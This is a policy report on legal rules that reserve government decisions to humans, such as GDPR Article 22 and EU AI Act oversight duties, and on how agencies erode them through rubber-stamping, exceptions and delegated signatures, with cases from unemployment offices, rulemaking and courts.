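# Human-only decision requirements in government and how they are worked around

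## What human-only decision requirements are and why governments adopt them

Some laws and policies require a human official to make a government decision, or to approve it personally, even where software could make the decision alone. These requirements appear in data protection law, AI regulation and the internal rules of civil services. Following them takes time and money, and agencies that find this burdensome often leave the rule in force but change how the work is done.

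Suppose a welfare office uses software to check each claim for disability support against the eligibility rules and the claimant's records, and the software proposes refusing one claim. By law, no refusal takes effect until a caseworker approves it, so the file appears on her screen with a short list of reasons and buttons to approve the refusal or send it back. How much this protects the claimant depends on things the statute may not cover: whether the caseworker reads the file, whether she could tell that the software had counted a one-off payment as regular income, whether her manager would back her if she disagreed, and how many other files are waiting.

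The office works under a *reserved-decision rule*, a rule that allows only a certain class of decider to take a decision. Many such rules do not concern machines. For example, a statute may reserve a decision to a minister, or to civil servants rather than contractors. A *human-only requirement* is a reserved-decision rule that excludes machines by requiring a human to take the decision or personally approve it. Governments have much longer experience with the other reserved-decision rules. That experience is useful, but it needs to be applied to machines with care, because a contractor who takes over a civil servant's decision is still a person, whom a court can question and who can refuse an order.

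### Four forms of the rule

The most direct form is a ban on *solely automated decisions*, meaning decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has such effects.

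Other rules require a named official or office to make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, is a partial example because it requires approval of each system rather than each decision. A federal department may not run a system for high-impact decisions until its deputy head, usually its most senior civil servant, has approved the system. For the gravest decisions, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

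A duty of personal approval applies to each individual decision. The EU's AI Act has one for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and governments may well want such systems most in those areas.

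The loosest form requires only that people oversee a system. Under the rest of Article 14, builders of high-risk AI must design their systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use.

Oversight differs in kind from approval. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain the difference by what happens when the human does nothing. Under a sign-off rule, the human is a "gate", and the process produces no output without her. Under an oversight rule, she is a "switch", and the system's output takes effect unless she stops or redirects it. Engineers have long used a numbered scale of automation that puts the two arrangements next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux think the scale hides the difference in kind between these levels. In the welfare office, a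 refusal at level 5 waits for the caseworker, while a refusal at level 6 goes out on Friday unless she objects.

By this test, an oversight duty alone is not a human-only requirement, because the machine's output stands unless a person overrides it. This report still covers oversight duties because legislators use them to address the same concerns, and because the same person can both oversee a machine and make the decisions reserved for humans.

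Under the same analysis, a mandatory signature is a gate however routine it becomes, so a caseworker who approves every refusal unread is still causally necessary to each one. Approving a proposed decision without examining it is called *rubber-stamping*, and it has the same causal structure as careful review. Baum and Laux accept this consequence. They write that the right causal position is typically necessary but not sufficient, and that the person also needs capacity, information and authority. The stricter standard of *meaningful human involvement* therefore requires involvement by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result.

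### What the European and Canadian texts require

Article 22 has three exceptions. It does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. Decisions made under any of the exceptions may use sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability claim, only under further conditions.

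A welfare office does not deal with claimants by contract, and consent means little from someone who needs the money, so only the statutory exception remains. For public bodies, Article 22 is therefore a default that legislatures can lift by passing a law that allows agencies to refuse claims by machine and includes safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples of what such laws may permit.

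The GDPR's 2016 wording still applies in the EU. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed a position on changes to the regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position. The British counterpart, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, already depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful".

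The AI Act approaches the welfare office from another side. Its Annex III, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce or revoke them. Article 14 then requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to deliver it in a state that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

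- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the agency to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but none of this obliges anyone to look at a particular refusal.

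These duties also do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that postponed it, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline, under Article 111(2), for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

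Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts decisions by impact, from Level I, where the effects are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very high and irreversible. The 2023 text allows a system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV it requires human intervention at specific points and a human to make the final decision. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the key improvements as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The listed improvements do not include a change to the requirement that a human make the final decision.

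The directive also covers more than Article 22. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to software that assists an officer, even where the officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a person. Doing so can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think it likely that the vast majority of AI deployments do not involve solely automated decisions.

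### What the rules are for

Legislators adopt these rules for at least five reasons, which the legal texts seldom keep apart.

The most familiar reason for requiring a human decision is that a person may catch the machine's errors. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for organisations to correct inaccurate data, minimise the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects, and Article 14 of the AI Act makes little sense unless overseers can notice when a system goes wrong.

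A caseworker can also judge a case that nobody foresaw. For example, software may correctly apply an income rule to a claimant whose former partner controls the bank account, even though the rule fits her badly. The GDPR's right to express one's point of view lets the claimant explain such circumstances, and the AI Act lets the overseer set the output aside "in any particular situation".

Somebody must also answer for the refusal to the claimant, an auditor or a tribunal. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, makes the strictest version of this argument in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She argues that an official with a duty to give reasons breaches it by letting anyone else write them, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine, because officials find the flaws in their reasons by writing them down. She objects to editing another's draft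 too, since a busy official tends to accept its framing. Dooling is writing about regulations, where each choice involves values. A routine benefit refusal involves fewer such choices, so her argument applies only in part.

Respect for the person affected is a separate reason for these requirements. A German lawyer's commentary, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties Article 22 to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine decision. A claimant can accept that the software makes mistakes less often than the caseworker and still want bad news to come from someone who could have decided otherwise.

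The fifth purpose is to check the use of state power. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out a policy depends on their cooperation, and some of them may refuse, stall, or talk to a journalist. An agency that automates the work no longer needs their cooperation. People who claim benefits are badly placed to resist, since they typically depend on the payments and are in a weak position relative to the authority, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* recognises. The need for human labour also slows a government down. Dooling describes a slide deck from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which proposed to delete half of all federal regulations with 7% of the human involvement that the job would otherwise require. The work it proposed to eliminate had slowed any administration that wanted to abolish regulations quickly.

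A rule can fail at the first of these purposes, catching errors, and still serve the last, restraining officials. Suppose an audit found that the caseworkers in the welfare office caught none of the software's mistakes. Their approval step would then do nothing for accuracy. But suppose a minister has the software's settings changed so that it refuses every claim from one district. Caseworkers who miss subtle miscalculations could still notice that. To block it, they need to see the files, know that they may withhold approval, and be able to do so without losing their jobs. A second program that rechecked every refusal might find more errors than any caseworker could, but it would not restrain the minister.

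This defence is limited, because a caseworker who clicks through refusals without looking will not notice the district either, so enough rubber-stamping destroys both functions. Ben Green, whose survey of 41 oversight policies is the best-known critique of them, goes further. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he argues that such policies "legitimize" flawed algorithms and let agencies shirk accountability for the harm. If he is right, an approval step without real review is worse for accountability than no step at all, because the agency can blame the caseworker and the caseworker can blame the software.

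### Underperformance, and three responses to it

Critics who say that a human-only requirement underperforms may mean that it makes decisions slower, more expensive, less accurate or less consistent across similar cases than some alternative would. The Canadian directive uses similar criteria, since it aims for decisions that are more "efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable".

A caseworker with software may make better decisions than one without it and still do worse than the software alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Decision tasks showed losses, and adding the human lowered performance where the AI was the stronger of the two. This is serious evidence against using approval steps to improve accuracy, though accuracy can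 be measured only where a right answer exists. Whether someone meets an income threshold has a right answer, but whether they face "exceptional hardship" mostly does not, and there a more consistent decider may just be wrong in the same way every time. Speed and cost are far easier to measure than dignity or restraint on ministers, which gives them an advantage in budget meetings.

An agency that finds the rule too burdensome can seek a lawful change. The legislature may amend the rule or pass the kind of statute that Article 22 allows for, or a competent authority may grant a *waiver*, which is official permission not to follow the rule, usually for a limited time or purpose. The agency can also break the rule by sending out refusals that nobody approved. Or it can use a *workaround*, a practice that avoids the burden of a rule while the rule stays in force. For example, it can keep the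 approval step but put two hundred refusals on one screen and give the caseworker a single button to approve them all. *Erosion* is a wider term for the gradual loss of a rule's practical effect, whether or not its text changes. Workarounds cause erosion, and repeated lawful waivers can too.

Whether a workaround violates the law depends on the statute's wording. If the statute requires only a caseworker's approval, the single button complies. If it requires meaningful human involvement, the same button probably does not, though a court may not rule on it until years after the refusals went out. Intent is a poor guide to whether a workaround is a violation. Some agencies will knowingly engage in what Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", talk of a human in the loop that serves to make a system look good. Others add the button in a software upgrade as their caseload grows and their staff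 does not.

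## Why costly requirements get worked around

An office that must put a person behind every decision has a limited number of staff hours in a week. If it decides every case that comes in, a simple division gives the average time for each:

minutes per decision = staff minutes ÷ cases

When an office's caseload grows faster than its staff, it can spend the same time on each case and let a backlog grow, or decide every case but spend less time on each. It can also treat fewer matters as decisions that need a person, for example by letting software settle the simple ones.

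Suppose the welfare office receives 100 claims a week and spends an hour on each. Claims then triple, and the office increases its staff by 42%. It now has 142 hours for 300 claims, or about 28 minutes per claim. If caseworkers still spend an hour on each claim, they decide 142 claims and add 158 to the backlog every week, and after ten weeks the backlog is about eleven weeks of work. To avoid a backlog without spending less time on each review, the office has to decide more than half of its claims without a caseworker.

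### Unemployment claims in the pandemic

American unemployment offices faced a harsher version of this problem in 2020. State agencies run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at six of them. From March to May 2020, new claims in these states were 11 to 33 times higher than in the same months of 2019. Excluding claims under a new pandemic programme that covered the self-employed, they were 10 to almost 25 times higher.

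The numbers in the example come from Minnesota. Under the federal Department of Labor's model for funding state staff, Minnesota's agency would have needed about 4,000 people, which its officials called impractical. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) puts this at nearly three times the agency's 1,500 employees and reports that staffing grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. The 42% comes from a state workforce report and may cover more than unemployment staff, so the example's 47% is only illustrative. Minnesota's new claims rose far more than threefold in spring 2020, but many took little staff time, since officials estimated that 95% of the programme's business was already self-service.

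In Florida, claims rose from about 73,000 to more than 2 million between the two springs, while officials increased staff by 93%. If those staff had tried to decide every claim as it arrived, they would have had about four minutes for a claim that previously got an hour.

The states fell behind and made worse decisions. Ho and colleagues report that before the pandemic about 90% of first payments went out within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50% and did not rise above 80% again until 2023. At the start of the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Every quarter, the Department of Labor audits a random sample of each state's eligibility decisions, marking them on fact-finding, legal reasoning and explanation. The share that passed dropped from over 80% to below 60%. Lack of time cannot explain all of this, because staff were also learning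 new programmes and facing a wave of fraud.

States also took work away from staff. GAO describes agencies automating some functions and steering claimants towards self-service, and Florida set up a voice system that answered questions without an employee. Congress waived the rule that only merit staff (employees hired through the civil service) could do certain work, so that states could bring in contractors.

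The division at the start of this section counts every staff minute equally, so it overstates how much an agency that is hiring fast can do. Hiring can reduce the time available for decisions for a while, because new staff need training. Arizona used to train the people who decide claims for six to eight weeks, and cut this to five. In California, according to Ho and colleagues, some tasks took two to five times longer after the agency took on extra staff early in the pandemic, because experienced employees had to stop and teach the new ones.

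### Who pays, who benefits and who can see

An agency under this pressure will tend to choose the response that causes it the least trouble, and a backlog causes trouble because it is easy to see. Claimants know how long they have waited, and some call their representatives. Federal law also requires states to pay unemployment benefits "when due", and the Department of Labor expects 87% of first payments to arrive within two or three weeks.

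Haste is harder to detect, since a refusal letter doesn't show how long anyone spent on the file. The department's audits test the quality of decisions, but they cover only 60 to 100 decisions per state each quarter, and failing them has few consequences. Ho and colleagues calculate that from 2010 to 2019, well before the surge, states met the department's quality standard just 52% of the time. A state that falls short has to write a corrective action plan, and states submitted 874 of these in 2022 for failings of all kinds. The only heavier penalty is to withdraw all of a state's administrative funding, which the department appears never to have done.

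The penalties for mistakes are also lopsided. In SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, states with high payment error rates bear part of the cost. Federal officials also measure how often states refuse or cut off households wrongly or without following the proper procedure. That rate was 34% in 2019 and 45% in 2023, but states pay no penalty for it. A manager who has to save caseworker time therefore has a reason to save it on refusals, where a mistake harms only the household.

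The agency has to find the staff to do whatever the legislature requires. Federal funding for running unemployment insurance follows the number of claims, and GAO found that it fell from about $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, a drop of about 32% after inflation. States had let staff go while the economy was good, so they were least able to handle the surge in claims when it came.

A rule is most likely to be worked around when it burdens the people who must follow it, and the people it protects are scattered and cannot tell whether anyone is following it. A requirement that officials personally review each benefit refusal closely fits this description. Rules that protect an organised industry are harder to work around because a trade association has lawyers who will notice a missing step.

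### Why the rule stays on the books

Opponents of a burdensome rule often leave it in place instead of repealing it, and sociologists and political scientists have offered several explanations for this.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article that organisations adopt many of their formal procedures because outsiders expect them. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it for show, does the work another way and avoids looking closely at the difference between the two. The public comment period on draft federal regulations may be an example. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) quotes E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, who compared the comment period to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that "in real life takes place in other venues". In his view, no administrator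 who wants to know what people think starts with a formal comment period. The agency holds one anyway because a court may strike down a regulation issued without it.

Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum plant for his 1954 book *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* and found a no-smoking rule that workers and managers ignored except when an inspector came. An insurance company had imposed the rule and nobody at the plant felt responsible for it, a pattern he called "mock bureaucracy". The same plant took its safety programme seriously because managers and workers saw a point in it. On Gouldner's account, a duty to review decisions will last if caseworkers believe their reviews catch things that matter, and will decay if they and their managers see it only as something the legislature wanted.

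Herbert Kaufman observed in *Red Tape* (1977) that one person's red tape may be another's treasured safeguard. SNAP's compulsory interview is both. Federal regulations require an eligibility worker to interview every applicant and check the documents, which protects public money and gives applicants a chance to explain themselves. Ho and colleagues note that people also commonly cite the interview, often available only during working hours, as the largest barrier to getting food assistance. During the pandemic, many states obtained permission to skip it for new applicants. Kaufman's point helps explain why such rules are so rarely repealed outright, since each has defenders who are usually right about what it protects.

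In all of these accounts, the rule can have worked well at first. Jacob Hacker, writing about the American welfare state, used the word "drift" for a change in a policy's effects that occurs because the world changes while the policy stays the same. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010) expect drift where opponents of a rule lack the votes to repeal it but the people who apply it have discretion. This fits the unemployment offices, where work tripled and the attention each claim received fell by half, without anyone having to amend the standards for deciding claims or even to want them weakened.

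Under these theories, agencies would respond differently when someone exposes the gap between the rule and actual practice. If the rule was mostly for show, the agency will restore the appearance of compliance. If practice drifted from the rule, officials may welcome the staff they need to apply it properly again.

### Making regulations without the public

If burden and low visibility explain workarounds, other burdensome procedures should show the same pattern. The best-measured American example is notice-and-comment rulemaking, a process federal agencies use to make regulations. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has generally required an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments, consider them, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect.

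The procedure was once fairly light. Starting in the 1970s, courts demanded fuller explanations, presidents added White House review, and Congress required more analysis. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that the process had become "ossified". Richard Pierce, another law professor, explained that an agency will make very few rules if each one takes five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and the courts then uphold only half of them.

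The 1946 Act lets agencies skip the proposal stage for "good cause", when advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress did not mean this as an "escape clause", according to the legislative history cited in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (1998), and courts have generally said that agencies should use it narrowly. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* found that judges differ over both the standard of review and the facts that justify the exception.

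Agencies have often skipped the proposal stage. GAO estimated that about half of the 4,658 final regulatory actions published in 1997 had no proposed rule. Most of these looked technical or administrative, but they included 11 of the year's 61 major rules, mainly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. For 2003 to 2010, GAO (2012) estimated that about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules had no proposed rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found 128 among the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11%. The 2026 count covers only rules labelled "interim final" or "direct final", so the lower figure does not show that agencies were skipping the stage less often.

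In the 2026 figures, agencies issued between three and ten of these rules a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, before returning to roughly the earlier range. Urgency plainly increases use of the good-cause exception, but that use also seems to have receded with the emergency, which counts against the idea that every shortcut becomes permanent. In April 2025, a presidential memorandum encouraged a different use, directing agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment wherever the exception allows.

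Defenders of the agencies reply that Congress intended many of these shortcuts, and the same figures partly support them. Of the 116 interim final rules that GAO reviewed, 82 cited good cause, but 53 cited some other statute, often alongside it. Thirty came from the Small Business Administration, which Congress had told to set up pandemic loans without waiting for public comment. An agency that uses an exception as Congress intended is not working around the requirement. GAO counted how often agencies left the normal process but did not judge whether they had claimed good cause properly, so its figures do not show how often they abused the exception.

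Agencies did invite comments on 115 of the 116 rules after publishing them, but by then the rule was usually in force, and for 64 of them no revised final rule had followed. Skipping the proposal can also save agencies work that the public never sees. GAO noted in 1998 that some agencies said they had not analysed the effects on small businesses because there was no proposed rule.

Guidance is the other suspected way around notice and comment. An agency can publish a document explaining how it reads the law, which needs no comment period and does not formally bind anyone, though a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may treat it as binding. Connor Raso looked for signs that five agencies were substituting guidance for regulations between 1996 and 2006. As Yackee and Yackee report, he found an average of only eight significant guidance documents for every hundred regulations. He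 relied on what agencies listed on their websites, so he may have missed informal letters and telephone calls, where substitution would be hardest to see. A case study suggests that agencies do avoid rulemaking, though in this case through recalls rather than guidance. The federal car safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its regulations and only one over a recall, and it moved from writing safety standards to recalling cars.

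### Does procedure really slow agencies down?

All of this assumes that notice and comment is burdensome enough to avoid, but the best evidence for that is weaker than the complaints suggest. Yackee and Yackee collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, matched each proposal to its final version, and compared the years up to 1975 with the later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified. If it had, the later period should show fewer rules, longer delays, more abandoned proposals and more use of substitutes. They found mixed and relatively weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. Agencies kept issuing historically large numbers of rules, and did so relatively quickly.

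Two other studies by Yackee and Yackee reach similar conclusions. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have been pending for a long time. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders, and the results suggest that state agencies also issue many rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes other researchers' study of 150 EPA rules, in which White House review had barely any meaningful association with how long a rule took. William Jordan followed 61 rules that a federal appeals court had sent back between 1985 and 1995, and in all but five cases the agency recovered at least part of what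 it had wanted.

Pierce was unconvinced. In his reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (GW Regulatory Studies Center), he argues that the question is how long is too long for a rulemaking, and he proposes measuring agencies against the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely meet. He also points out that a great many people with first-hand knowledge of particular agencies think ossification does serious harm.

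The two sides are partly measuring different things, since an agency can work as fast as it did in 1960 and still finish later than Congress wanted. Yackee and Yackee also accept that some rules were badly hampered, and they mention the workplace safety agency's long, unsuccessful attempt to regulate ergonomics. They chose the Interior Department because it had existed throughout the period, which allowed a before-and-after comparison but left out the agencies founded around 1970 that were the source of many of the complaints. Their data are good evidence about ordinary rules but much weaker evidence about the most contested ones.

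This finding limits the argument of this section. A procedure can sound intolerable in officials' stories and still cause little trouble in the typical case, so a burden alone is not enough to infer a workaround. Another explanation is possible, though the studies do not settle it. If agencies send urgent matters through the good-cause exception, the remaining rules may move quickly through the normal route because the exception has reduced the pressure on it.

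### Environmental review, Senate confirmation and treaties

In three other American procedures, the usual response to cost has been to decide that a matter does not need the full procedure.

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires a detailed impact statement before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Statements finished in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years to prepare, according to a 2014 GAO report. Agencies can avoid writing one if the action falls into a category they have already found to have no significant effect, known as a categorical exclusion. The report cited an official estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full statements.

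Most of those exclusions are reasonable, since work like repainting a federal building doesn't need a four-year study. But agencies can take a legitimate exclusion further than the law allows, as happened with oil and gas drilling. Congress created special exclusions for some wells in 2005, and GAO reported in 2009 that the Bureau of Land Management had used them for more than a quarter of the drilling permits it approved from 2006 to 2008. In many cases the bureau had not complied with the statute or with its own guidance.

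The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the most senior federal officials. The average wait for confirmation roughly doubled between Ronald Reagan's presidency and Donald Trump's first term, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. Presidents can fill the gap with acting officials, who can generally serve for 210 days under the Vacancies Act of 1998, or longer while a nomination is pending. Some administrations have gone further, leaving the post vacant and delegating its duties to someone without the acting title. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that William Perry Pendley had unlawfully run the Bureau of Land Management for 424 days under such an arrangement.

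In September 2025 the Senate's majority changed the chamber's procedure so that one vote could confirm many nominees. The Senate confirmed 48 in a single vote that month and another 107 in October. All of them have the Senate's formal consent, but the Senate no longer has to spend separate floor time on each one.

Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents can avoid this requirement by making an executive agreement with the other country instead. A 2001 study by the Congressional Research Service, prepared for the Senate, found that the United States concluded about twice as many treaties as executive agreements in its first fifty years. Between 1889 and 1939 the proportions were reversed, and between 1939 and 1993 executive agreements made up more than 90% of the total.

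This is the largest of the four shifts, and the one Congress has most plainly accepted. Many executive agreements rest on a statute that authorised them in advance or on a later vote of both houses, so Congress still takes part, but without the two-thirds requirement. Since 1972 the law has also required presidents to report these agreements to Congress. The count therefore shows that presidents have relied less on the treaty procedure, but it doesn't show that they escaped control.

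### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

In each of these cases, a person who could refuse or be held to account still made the decision. The four procedures show how officials avoid a burdensome way of deciding, but not what happens when no person decides.

The amount of work people could do also limited how far the avoidance could go. An official working from a categorical exclusion still has to read the application, and an acting secretary has no more time than a confirmed one. Software that can process 100 claims can usually process 300 at little extra cost. The incentive to avoid a human-only requirement could therefore be much stronger than in these examples, though none of them includes a measure of it.

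The comparison is also a poor guide to accuracy. Public comment and Senate consent exist largely to give people a say, and no test can establish whether a treaty was the correct one. But a benefits agency may one day have good evidence that its software decides claims better than its staff do. An official who bypasses the human step could then argue that he is protecting claimants, which a president who avoids the Senate cannot argue in the same way.

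Finally, agencies leave public traces when they avoid these four procedures. A trade association can check the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to see whether an agency published a proposed rule. Federal agencies issued 1,177 major rules in twelve years, few enough for GAO's analysts to review the exceptions one by one. By contrast, Michigan alone received nearly 2.5 million unemployment claims in three months of 2020, and no similar journal records how closely anyone read them.

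## When officials sign decisions that others have made

When an official holds a legal power, staff usually gather the facts, compare the options and draft the order, and then the official signs it. If the official only signs, somebody else has made the decision, even though the document looks exactly as the law requires. This is the oldest way around a reserved-decision rule, and it needs no exemption or new procedure. Judges have found it much easier to say what an official must do before signing than to find out whether the official did it.

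### The Morgan cases

A 1921 American statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at stockyards, after a "full hearing". Secretary Henry Wallace cut the fees at Kansas City in 1933, and dozens of agents sued. They claimed that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had missed the oral argument, had not read their briefs, and knew only what his department's employees had told him.

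In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the agents had not received a full hearing if these claims were true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence in Wallace's absence and subordinates could sift it, but whoever made the order had to consider the evidence and the arguments.

The agents now had to prove what Wallace had done, so he testified. The record had about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. Wallace said that he had dipped into it to get its drift, read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and talked to his staff. When the case came back in 1938, the Supreme Court struck down the order because the government's own lawyers in the case had drafted the findings and the agents had never had a chance to answer them. The Court did not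 say whether Wallace's review was enough, but it added that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required.

A third decision, in 1939, concerned the disputed fees, which the trial court was holding. Wallace then issued a new order for the same period, and the agents' lawyers questioned him again about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that this questioning should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought an official with a similar task deserved the same respect.

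The 1941 decision did not overrule the 1936 one, but it made it very hard to enforce. Whether "the one who decides" has heard depends on what that official read and thought, and the official is usually the best witness to it. If lawyers cannot question him, a court cannot tell whether he signed without reading or spent a week on the file. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed such questioning after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", but a challenger usually needs inside information to make that showing. The restriction had a good reason, since without it every company that lost a case could put a cabinet member in the witness box.

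### Ministers and their civil servants

In British government, civil servants normally make decisions in a minister's name, and the courts accept this. In 1942 a senior official in the Ministry of Works requisitioned a food factory owned by Carltona Ltd. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene replied that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that the official's decision "is, of course, the decision of the minister". The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for giving an important matter to an official who is too junior.

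Under the Carltona principle, a minister who never sees the file has not evaded the requirement to decide, because the law treats the minister and the department as one. This makes sense if the legislature named the minister so that a politician would take the blame, but much less sense if it wanted the minister's own judgment, as *R v Adams* showed.

In July 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. The law allowed this if it appeared to the Secretary of State that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism, but a more junior minister signed the order. Adams twice tried to escape from prison and was convicted of both attempts in 1975. A senior lawyer had advised the government in 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each case personally, but this advice only became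 public many years later.

The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2020. There was no sign that the Secretary of State had considered the case, so the detention was unlawful, and a person held unlawfully cannot commit the offence of escaping from lawful custody. Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, relied heavily on the drafting, which gave the decision to the Secretary of State in one paragraph and allowed junior ministers to sign the order in another. He also considered the gravity of the power to detain people without trial, and he saw no evidence that one minister could not have handled the cases.

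A legislature can therefore displace Carltona by separating the decision from the signature and giving the decision to one named person. But Adams did not win until 47 years after the order, with the help of papers that the government could have lost or destroyed. In 2023 Parliament passed a law to treat such orders as valid after all.

Carltona gives little support to an agency that wants software to decide in a minister's name. Lord Greene's reasoning depended on a chain of people in which each could discipline or dismiss the one below, and the minister at the top answered to Parliament. This chain can include a civil servant who uses software but not software that decides by itself, although the minister could still answer to Parliament for installing it.

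### Signatures and letters produced by machine

Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In July 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the president does not have to sign by hand. He may tell a subordinate to apply his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that copies handwriting, but he may not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama had a bill signed this way in May 2011, when he was in France and surveillance powers were about to expire.

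The opinion distinguished making a decision from signing it, as Lord Kerr later did in *Adams*. Neither an autopen signature nor a handwritten one proves that the president made the decision, so anyone who wants to know has to look for other evidence, such as a note of the president's instruction.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter announcing something that no official had decided. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. An officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter said that Pintarich could settle his debt, including the interest, by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date. The officer did not see the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

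Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so the tax office had made no decision that could bind it.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies work, and that computers now carry out some or all of the process without human thought. He also thought it bad for public administration if an agency could send a taxpayer a clear official letter and later disown it because of what had been in an officer's mind, which the taxpayer had no way of seeing.

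In this case, the majority's test, under which there is no decision without a mind, protected the agency from its own mistake at the taxpayer's expense, though it may sound like a defence of human judgment. The test could also make a machine's refusals harder to challenge, because Australia's main judicial review statute lets people challenge "decisions". Kerr's approach would hold agencies to what their computers send out, but would also make it easier for them to claim that a computer's output is a valid exercise of an official's power. The majority's test may not apply to systems that agencies build to decide cases, because the majority was dealing with a letter that went wrong. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by deeming a computer's output to be an official's decision.

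### The humanities grants

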